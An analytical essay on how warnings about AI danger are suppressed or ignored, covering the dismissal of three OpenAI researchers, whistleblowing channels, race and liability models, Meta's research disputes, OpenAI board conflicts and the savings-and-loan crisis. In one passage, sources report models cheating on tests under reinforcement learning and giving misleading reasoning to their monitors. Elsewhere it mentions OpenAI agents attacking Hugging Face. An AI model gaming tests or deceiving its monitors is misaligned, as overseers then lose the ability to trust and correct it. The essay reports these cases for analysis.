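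On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

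OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", The Standard reported. A week later the researchers published their letter to the company's oversight bodies, with separate accounts of what each had been told.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
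| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

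In the letter, Korbak and colleagues deny being The Information's source and say the article damaged their work on an agreement between companies. They also mention rumours inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody ever raised this allegation with them. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (statement reprinted in The Indian Express, 2026). They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said they would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with the outside evaluator.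 OpenAI later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled, or the further breach. It also hasn't explained what Wang did wrong if her access was acceptable. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied its rules to them as it would to anyone else.

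Some of the circumstances count against the simplest account of retaliation. Wang had signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but so had many others at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues state that 394 employees signed it and don't claim that OpenAI dismissed the others, so public dissent alone was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. The company's leaders also said that they agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but the company told the Journal that it would soon announce continuing work with several outside safety organisations. Still, the three were more prominent than most signatories and had closer ties to outside investigators. A company that wanted to discourage those ties could dismiss only them.

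Comparing the researchers with the other employees security staff interviewed would be more informative. It would support the researchers' account if some of those employees had also written to outsiders on Signal, had never criticised the company, and kept their jobs. Evidence that OpenAI dismissed uncritical staff for similar conduct on other occasions would support the company's account. Neither side has published such a comparison.

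### How a justified dismissal can silence colleagues

A chilling effect depends on what colleagues believe, and they may have little evidence to judge by. Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished its critics would have strong reasons to deny it, so OpenAI's remaining staff can learn very little from its denial.

Some invented numbers show how far a reasonable colleague might change her mind. Suppose that in September she thought there was a 10% chance that her company punishes critics on pretexts. She reckons that a company that does this would have a 20% chance of dismissing three prominent critics at once in a given year. A company that doesn't would have a 2% chance, because three such people rarely commit serious misconduct together. After the dismissals, her estimate should be

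(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53%

Her reasoning is correct, but her company may still be innocent. If the company denies inventing its reasons, the probability that it did stays at 53%, because she would expect a denial whether or not it was guilty. Confirmation of a serious breach by an independent person who examines the evidence would lower that probability. If a company that had invented its reasons would pass the examination only one time in ten, the probability falls back to about 10%.

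Her starting estimate matters a great deal, and at OpenAI it may not have been low. thezvi recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed earlier, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. The January dispute could also have raised the estimate among staff who believed the executive. OpenAI gave a specific reason in that case and the argument continued, so naming an offence does little to settle a dispute unless someone independent can check it.

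Employees can also go silent after a colleague's dismissal because they don't know what to avoid. If a company dismisses someone for emailing design documents to a journalist, colleagues learn not to do that, and deterring it is legitimate. Colleagues who deal with METR can't learn any such rule from Korbak's account of his own dismissal.

A 1986 study described by The Decision Lab fits this explanation. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani gave questionnaires to more than 300 employees of a public utility. Employees who were unsure what their role required distorted messages to their superiors more, and those who trusted their supervisor distorted them less. The employees described their own behaviour, so the study can't show that uncertainty caused the distortion.

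OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little. thezvi, who is sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that an employer can have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining a dismissal. He argues that OpenAI would therefore have to prove its tolerance in other ways, and treats clear rules on contact with outside safety organisations as an early test.

There is little direct evidence that colleagues have gone quiet. Korbak repeated to the Journal the letter's claim that former colleagues had told the three they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but none of those colleagues has confirmed it publicly. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but so would an ordinary reluctance to discuss former colleagues during a dispute.

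The contrast with September is suggestive. On 10 September, Balesni posted publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Counting how often OpenAI's remaining safety staff posted such criticism before and after the dismissals would show whether it became less common. Staff at other AI companies would have to be counted too, because public alarm about AI was also changing that autumn. The counts would still leave out private conversations with managers and evaluators, which matter more for finding faults.

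The warning about chain of thought was already public when OpenAI dismissed the employees who wrote it, so the dismissals could not have hidden it. If the dismissals did harm, it was by discouraging later warnings about faults that nobody outside the company has heard of. In the waiting-time model, this effect is a lower λ for all staff, including people who had never had a warning blocked.

### What staff know about internal channels

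Whether employees use an internal channel depends partly on whether they know about it and trust it. Four AI companies said in a survey that their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). This matters in AI because a test result may suggest a danger long before anyone can prove it. But the companies' answers describe written policies and don't show whether staff believe them.

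In interviews, AIWI found that many current and former employees of frontier AI companies did not know, understand or trust their internal reporting systems. One insider felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Asking how to blow the whistle can mark someone as a potential whistleblower, so having to ask for the procedure may deter employees before they have anything to report. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI examined that had published its whistleblowing policies.

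Another insider expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The business students said something similar about labels and relationships twenty-two years earlier. Other AI employees interviewed by AIWI suspected that a report would have no effect. AIWI did not publish how many people it interviewed on these points or what share held each view. It also campaigns on the subject, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to it.

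AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how companies assess the reports. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions that only employees of these companies should be able to answer. Every question is optional, including the employer's name, which protects respondents but makes the companies hard to compare. AIWI plans to publish a report and says it does not intend to rank the companies.

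Employees who believe warnings are useless may sometimes be wrong. AIWI reviewed the cases of six insiders who raised concerns at AI companies under their own names, and found that all had tried internal channels first and later gone outside. Some change at the company followed in every case. However, the review covers only cases that became known, and an insider whose warning achieved nothing is less likely to be included. The cases also suggest that an employee who thinks an internal report alone will fail may be right.

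Even asking staff about internal whistleblower channels can meet resistance. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI ran a campaign asking employees of AI companies whether they supported such channels, and says one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

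## Why executives and boards hold warnings back

An executive can simply overrule a warning, as one at OpenAI did with the two employees' emails about weak security. A motive for suppression has to explain why an executive would keep the board, regulators or the public from knowing about the warning.

Executives and boards at an AI company might hold warnings back to keep pace with rivals' releases, to avoid legal liability for known dangers, to keep investors' confidence, or because they sincerely believe the danger is small. One person can have all four motives at once, so outsiders often can't tell which one led to the decision.

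### Deadlines and rivals

A company that delays a release to fix a fault bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the added safety benefits other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, three competing labs get through the "takeoff" period of rapid progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much they put into research. A lab that holds back alone doesn't slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. The figures come from an illustrative calibration, so the gap between them matters more than the exact numbers.

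An executive who accepts this reasoning may see little point in acting on a warning, since the company would lose its position and the world would be hardly any safer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to countries in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic has also written that without global coordination, companies would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

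People in a simplified AI race behave much as this argument predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. They chose the unsafe option less often when it carried a high personal risk, but they still sometimes chose it. This suggests that a warning has the least effect on a company that thinks it is losing, though a game can't show how a chief executive would behave with a real company at stake.

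Companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But by then the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The pause shows that a company can slow down after a public failure, but it is weaker evidence of how the company treats a warning that only its own staff have seen.

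All of this explains why executives neglect warnings better than it explains why they suppress them. Rivalry gives an executive a reason to hide a warning only if he expects someone who learned of it to force his company to stop while its competitors carried on.

### A warning that a rival cannot check

A company with alarming evidence might do best to show it to its competitor, because if both stopped together, neither would fall behind. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines why this can fail. It models two competing labs, each with an early warning system whose results only that lab can see. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

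The paper's first result is a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's behavior depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In the trap, both labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action.

Some invented numbers show how such a trap could work. Suppose a safety project costs a lab $1 billion and removes a danger in its own model that would otherwise cost it $10 billion. A lab that starts the project alone also loses $4 billion of business. Its rival gains $1 billion of that, and other companies gain the rest.

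If its rival isn't doing the work, starting costs a lab $5 billion in total, so it should wait until it puts the risk above 50%. If both labs are already doing the work, a lab that quits saves $1 billion and gains $1 billion of business, so it should continue as long as it puts the risk above 20%. Between 20% and 50%, each lab should do whatever the other is doing. Two labs that have never started the work will therefore keep racing at a risk of 45%, even though they would continue the work at a risk of 25% if they had already started.

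Disclosure could get them out of the trap if each believed the other. But a lab that frightens its competitor into pausing gains ground, so the competitor has reason to suspect exaggeration. Say the second lab thinks there is a 20% chance of an imminent danger. A warning system raises the alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. The table gives the second lab's estimate after it hears an alarm:

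| What the second lab believes about the first | Its new estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| The first lab reports only real alarms | 67% |
| With no alarm to report, it would invent one half the time | 29% |
| The same, but the second lab can catch nine in ten invented alarms | 58% |

The second lab starts its safety project, alone if necessary, when the estimate is 67% or 58%, but keeps racing when it is 29%. The warning and the evidence behind it are the same in all three rows.

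The paper's second result is that a lab can damage trust by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. This condition is hard to meet for companies that guard their models and test methods from each other. The paper also assesses how easily labs could manipulate current warning systems, and offers a simplified way to score warnings. The scoring comes from a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, about models that secretly pursue their own goals.

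The industry's public warnings in September 2026 met this kind of suspicion. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain, and reported that they appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax that would help China. An executive who expects this reception has less reason to publish a true warning, although the board could still ask to see the evidence.

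Better monitoring may not be enough to make rivals stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that are unsure whether the other is rational. According to the results quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, firms with little trust in each other always race to disaster, while firms with intermediate trust may either stop at once or race to the end. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped can risk waiting for the rival to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

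A small disaster might not end the deadlock either. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it would hardly slow a race in which the loser gets almost nothing, unless it led to new liability rules or otherwise changed what the companies stood to gain. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this, because the company slowed Astra, although it still planned to release the model.

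### Liability and the value of not knowing

Legal exposure gives a company a more direct reason to hide a danger, and sometimes a reason never to look for it. Strategic ignorance means avoiding a test or an inquiry because its result would create a duty to act. This can be rational for a company if a court will later ask what it knew, even though free information can't hurt someone who decides alone, since she can always ignore it.

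Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being able to help criminals carry out serious attacks. A reliable test costs $2 million. If the test finds the dangerous ability, the company must spend $60 million to remove it before release, because releasing the model anyway would cost the company far more. If the company releases a dangerous model without testing it, the public suffers $500 million of harm, but the company pays only $50 million because nobody can show that it knew about the danger.

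Without the test, the company expects to lose 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. With the test, it expects to lose $2 million plus 20% of $60 million, or $14 million. So it doesn't test, even though the public then faces $100 million of expected harm. A free test would not change the decision, since the company would still expect to lose $2 million more with the test than without it.

In symbols, the company tests only if

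t + pF < pL

where t is the price of the test, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, F is the cost of the repair and L is what an untested danger costs the company. If F is larger than L, no test is cheap enough. Several changes to the rules would reverse the choice:

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays $50 million for a danger it didn't know about | $10 million | $14 million | Don't test |
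| Company pays for all harm, known or not | $100 million | $14 million | Test |
| $5 million fine for not testing | $15 million | $14 million | Test |
| Law accepts a $30 million repair | $10 million | $8 million | Test |

A company could avoid the fine by running a poor test that also costs $2 million but misses three-quarters of dangerous models. The company's expected cost would then be $12.5 million, which is less than if it ran an honest test or paid the fine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the related objection that limits on acceptable risk may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. A regulator that requires a test therefore also has to judge how hard the testers tried.

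Disclosure duties can have the same perverse effect. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a seller who would test its product and disclose the result voluntarily may decline to test if the law makes disclosure mandatory. Under a mandate, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, whereas otherwise they would suspect it of hiding a bad result.

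Suppose a product is worth $100 to buyers if it is good and $40 if it is faulty, and both are equally likely. If the law forces every seller to publish its test results, buyers can infer that a seller with no published results hasn't tested, so they pay it the average value, $70. A seller that tests gets $100 half the time and $40 the other half, which also averages $70, so it gains nothing by testing.

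If disclosure is voluntary, a seller that publishes no result may have tested and hidden a bad one, so buyers offer only $40 for its product. A seller that tests and publishes only good results still averages $70, so testing is now worth up to $30. In this example, the seller has a reason to test because it can hide bad results.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that mandatory disclosure is clearly better for information companies already have, but that companies acquire more information about risks when disclosure is voluntary, so society could be better off under the voluntary rule. They first assumed that companies pay nothing for the harm their products cause, but according to the abstract, the result also holds under negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, where a company pays regardless,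 the two disclosure rules have the same effect because customers no longer need the information.

Enforcement doesn't remove the problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a regulator that can detect and fine companies for withholding results. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but companies also search for less information. The best policy sometimes tolerates a little selective reporting.

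These models only partly fit AI. They assume that buyers pay less for a product that might be faulty, but a customer who uses an AI system to write software loses nothing directly if the same system could help a stranger build a weapon. The company loses few sales by staying silent about that danger, so it has much less reason to test when disclosure is voluntary. Liability for all harm would give it a stronger reason, as long as it could afford to pay. Requiring companies to run the test as well as publish the result would also close the gap that Matthews and Postlewaite identified.

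AI companies test for dangerous abilities and publish unwelcome results. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cyberattacks. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would have avoided learning this. Companies are more likely to choose ignorance in areas where nobody expects them to test. Researchers at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about what happens when a developer discloses a danger before it has a remedy. The report concludes that developers may have strong reasons to suppress such information without legal protection. Some participants favoured safe harbours, which would limit the legal consequences of early disclosure and so give developers less reason to avoid learning about dangers.

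### Meta's research on children

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faces the best-documented allegations that a technology company changed its research because of legal risk. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies, including some on how Instagram affected teenagers. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's virtual reality research and alleged that, weeks after Haugen's leak, the company had tightened its rules for studying sensitive subjects.

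According to their account, which The Washington Post first reported, Meta suggested that researchers could reduce the risk by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications from a court's demands. It also suggested that they could describe their findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his boss had made him delete recordings of an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality.

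Meta said the employees had put together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The number of studies shows that Meta didn't stop all such research, but employees also complained about restrictions on which questions researchers could ask and how they could record the answers. Some of the alleged advice has an innocent explanation. A researcher who calls a practice illegal is giving a legal opinion she may not be qualified to give. Legal privilege doesn't necessarily keep a finding from executives, who can read what their lawyers read, but it keeps the finding from courts and regulators, who could also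 act on it. To tell caution from suppression, an investigator would have to compare the researchers' drafts with the final reports and check whether the substance was still there.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages about its research on teenagers. She found signs that lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings to limit liability. Meta said these were ordinary conversations between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted any research findings. The ruling decided which documents Meta had to hand over, not whether it had broken the law.

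Another dispute concerns a study that Meta began in 2020. School districts suing the company allege that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the study and kept the result private. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, as participants who already thought Facebook was bad for them might feel better after leaving it. The objection is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Meta had then run a better study and published it.

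Juries have since found against Meta in two broader cases. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had harmed her as a child. Meta said it would appeal. Neither verdict settled whether lawyers had blocked the virtual-reality research. Many other suits by families, school districts and states were still pending.

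Other companies may also draw the wrong lesson from the cases. Plaintiffs have used Meta's own studies against it, and an executive elsewhere could conclude that it is safer not to run such studies. That would be true only if courts were more lenient with a company that never investigated than with one that investigated and failed to act.

### Investors

OpenAI and Anthropic spent 2026 preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. One might expect a chief executive in that position to say as little as possible about danger.

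Both companies talked constantly about the dangers of their technology. Their chief executives warned the United Nations and called for regulation in the weeks when investors were paying most attention. Such warnings may not frighten investors much, because they also imply that the technology is powerful. The Associated Press noted that they can also make the company look responsible.

Executives who talk publicly about extinction may still be less open about faults in the products they sell now, because a warning that a model on sale can't be monitored properly might delay revenue or prompt customers to leave. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is better evidence of openness than general talk about extinction, since it concerned a particular model and came with limits on who could use its strongest abilities.

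Share prices offer little help in judging this motive. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on 24 November, the day Axios published employees' fears about unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions the fall but gives no evidence that the Axios article caused it. A stock exchange listing gives managers a share price to protect, but American securities law also lets shareholders sue a company that misleads them about an important risk. None of these reports identifies a particular warning that an AI executive hid to protect a share sale, so for now the motive is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it.

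### When executives and researchers disagree

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could still solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

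The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating raises its score. The most advanced models were also showing less of their reasoning, or giving misleading versions of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff said they feared that executives would put profits first.

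The report describes open arguments inside the companies, but it doesn't show that anyone suppressed a warning. Some leaders have publicly expressed the same worries as the researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Readers also can't tell from two dozen unnamed sources how many employees hold each view, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist.

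Leaders including Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justify carrying on by pointing to medical breakthroughs, faster science and less inequality, and by arguing that if America held back, China could overtake it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said that speed and safety don't necessarily conflict, and that the company would not speed up training and release until it was confident enough in its models' safety. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

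An executive and a researcher may agree about how risky a model is and still disagree about whether to release it. If both think a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the researcher may find that intolerable, while the executive thinks a Chinese company would soon take a 3% risk if his own company stopped. Better evidence about the model won't resolve this, because they disagree about what would happen if the company stopped.

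In August, OpenAI was slowing Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of danger. Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had rivals and investors to consider, so those pressures alone can't explain why they reached opposite conclusions. Their models also differed, so the comparison is loose.

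A sincere executive may still keep a warning from the directors because he expects them to overreact. His own interests may have shaped that expectation without his noticing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests guarding against this by setting the limit on acceptable risk before the results arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to fit a release date.

### How a board can stay uninformed

Directors have less to gain from ignorance than managers do, partly because they have a legal duty to seek information. In 2019, the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after contaminated ice cream killed three people. He alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. But a board that makes a genuine effort to set up reporting will usually meet the legal duty, even if the reports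 leave out what matters.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back.

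In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast that OpenAI's directors had learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the company's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them almost unable to judge how well those processes worked.

OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be a minor research preview, so its managers may not have thought the launch important enough to mention to the board. Inaccurate statements about safety procedures are more serious, because directors would use them to decide what else to ask.

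The journalist Keach Hagey later described two examples. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the panel had reviewed it. A director heard about this from an employee in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Microsoft first denied the India test, then confirmed to The New York Times that it had run a small one and said the panel had approved it afterwards.

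In the first example, the board discovered the problem because a director asked for a document. In the second, discovery depended on luck, because no director knew about the test and so none could have asked about it. The employee in the corridor was the second route in the waiting-time model, which management did not control.

After Altman's return, a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. OpenAI said the firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, the company published a summary, which said the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also said the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. When Toner gave her account two months later,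 Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited these conclusions in reply.

They don't contradict her, since a board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes him, without thinking any particular product is unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders can't check whether the reviewers examined her claims about safety procedures or what they found.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. If a chief scientist with a seat on the board felt he had to warn the other directors in secret, a junior researcher had little reason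 to trust the official channels.

The secrecy also weakened the memo. Sutskever testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked it with some of the people it described. He said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. The directors acted on his memo without giving Altman a chance to answer it, and they gave almost no reasons when employees and investors demanded them.

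## Moral hazard when small failures are absorbed or hidden

People who quietly repair the damage from a developer's failures also influence how much risk the developer takes next. *Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the harm from failure. Most of the evidence for it comes from insurance and banking, where economists can measure the losses.

### A shortcut that pays because others absorb its failures

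Suppose a team at an AI company can skip a slow safety check before each software update. Skipping it gains the team 10 units of money, but the update then fails one time in five, and each failure costs 80. Failures therefore cost an average of 16 per skipped check, so the shortcut loses 6 on average, and a team that pays for its own failures won't take it.

Now suppose another department repairs half the failures at its own expense. The team's average cost falls to 8, so the shortcut gains it 2 and the team takes it. The company as a whole still loses 6 each time, because the other department loses 8. In symbols, the team takes the shortcut if

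g > (1 − s)pL

where g is the gain, p is the chance of failure, L is the cost of a failure and s is the share of failures that others absorb. With these numbers, anything above 37.5% is enough.

If the other department also keeps no record of its repairs, the company's figures show that one in ten updates fails instead of one in five. The missing records cause trouble even after the moral hazard is gone. A new head of development might correct the incentive by making the team pay for every failure, but still approve the shortcut because the recorded failure rate leads her to calculate wrongly that it gains 2 on average.

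More experience would normally correct her. The shortcut breaks even at a failure rate of 12.5%, and the table gives the chance that the recorded rate is below that, so that a bad shortcut looks good:

| | Every failure recorded | Half the failures unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 updates | 38% | 74% |
| After 100 updates | 3% | 80% |

With complete records, a hundred updates almost always expose the mistake. With half the failures missing, they make her more confident in it.

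So far the company only loses the same small amount repeatedly. A single failure does more damage if the team, trusting its record, starts using the shortcut on something more dangerous, such as agents with access to customers' computers. The claim that damage grows depends on that step, and a team that assesses the risk of each new use separately would not take it.

### The savings-and-loan crisis

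American regulators absorbed and hid failures on a large scale in the 1980s. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. A federal fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), insured the deposits. The insurance prevented panics, but it also left savers with no reason to check whether their thrift was sound.

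In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to reduce inflation, and interest rates rose sharply, with three-month Treasury bills paying 16.3% by May 1981. Thrifts had to offer savers more while their old mortgages earned the same. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, report that 415 thrifts were insolvent by 1982 according to their own figures, and that many more would have been if they had valued their mortgages at market prices.

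The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, closed few of them. Instead it lowered the capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) they had to hold from 5% of assets to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982. It also wrote accounting rules that let them report more capital than ordinary accounting allowed. A thrift that took over a failing one could count the gap between the failing thrift's debts and the value of its assets as "goodwill" and write it off over 40 years.

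Lowering the requirements was forbearance, a bet that the problem would pass. The accounting rules went further by making the losses harder for anyone else to see, and they let FSLIC avoid admitting how much it would eventually owe.

An insolvent thrift that stays open has a strong reason to gamble. If a thrift with $95 million in assets and $100 million in deposits closes today, its owners get nothing and the insurer pays $5 million. Suppose it instead stays open and makes an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $20 million. The investment loses $5 million on average, but the owners keep $5 million if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, so they expect to gain $2.5 million. The insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $12.5 million.

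Congress made such bets easier with laws in 1980 and 1982 that relaxed the limits on what thrifts could pay savers and let them move into riskier lending. Edward Kane, an economist who followed the crisis closely, called the insolvent thrifts zombies. They offered high rates to attract deposits and charged borrowers less, which cut healthy competitors' profits and pushed some of those competitors towards insolvency too.

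As the decade went on, regulators took longer to close or sell insolvent thrifts, and each one generally cost more:

| Year | Thrifts closed or sold | Average months already insolvent | Cost per $100 of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 11 | 5.4 | $11.50 |
| 1982 | 63 | 12.9 | $4.60 |
| 1984 | 22 | 23.4 | $14.60 |
| 1986 | 46 | 30.6 | $24.60 |
| 1988 | 205 | 42.0 | $31.00 |
| 1990 | 316 | 49.0 | $28.40 |

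These figures, which Kane and Yu take from an earlier study, don't prove that waiting raised the cost. Commercial property lost value in the same years, and regulators may have dealt with the easy cases first.

Most of the thrifts that got extra time did not recover quickly. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 445 that received forbearance between December 1982 and September 1986. It also followed 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the start of that period. By the end, 65 were solvent again, 80 were open but still insolvent, and 77 had closed, merged or needed help from the insurer. Brumbaugh (1989) reported 468 insolvent thrifts, with $126 billion in assets, at the end of 1986.

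### What the delay cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of forbearance for 1,130 thrifts that failed between 1980 and 1991. It concluded that $66 billion of the $127 billion cost came from regulators failing to close them as soon as they became insolvent, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*.

That study looked only at thrifts that failed. Prompt closure would also have cost money at thrifts that were briefly insolvent and then recovered, so leaving them out makes delay look worse than it was. In *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, DeGennaro and Thomson (1992) avoided this problem by following thrifts with too little capital, whether or not they later failed. They took all 996 thrifts that fell short of capital standards in December 1979, dropped 44 that closed or merged within a year, and traced the other 952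 until July 1992.

Of the 952 thrifts, 532 had failed or merged into a thrift that later failed, and only 186 were still open and independent. DeGennaro and Thomson estimated that dealing with all 952 in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion. The 361 that regulators closed directly had already cost $20.3 billion, discounted to 1980. The $8.4 billion estimate depends on how long the mortgages and deposits had left to run, but it rises to only $13.8 billion under the most pessimistic assumptions.

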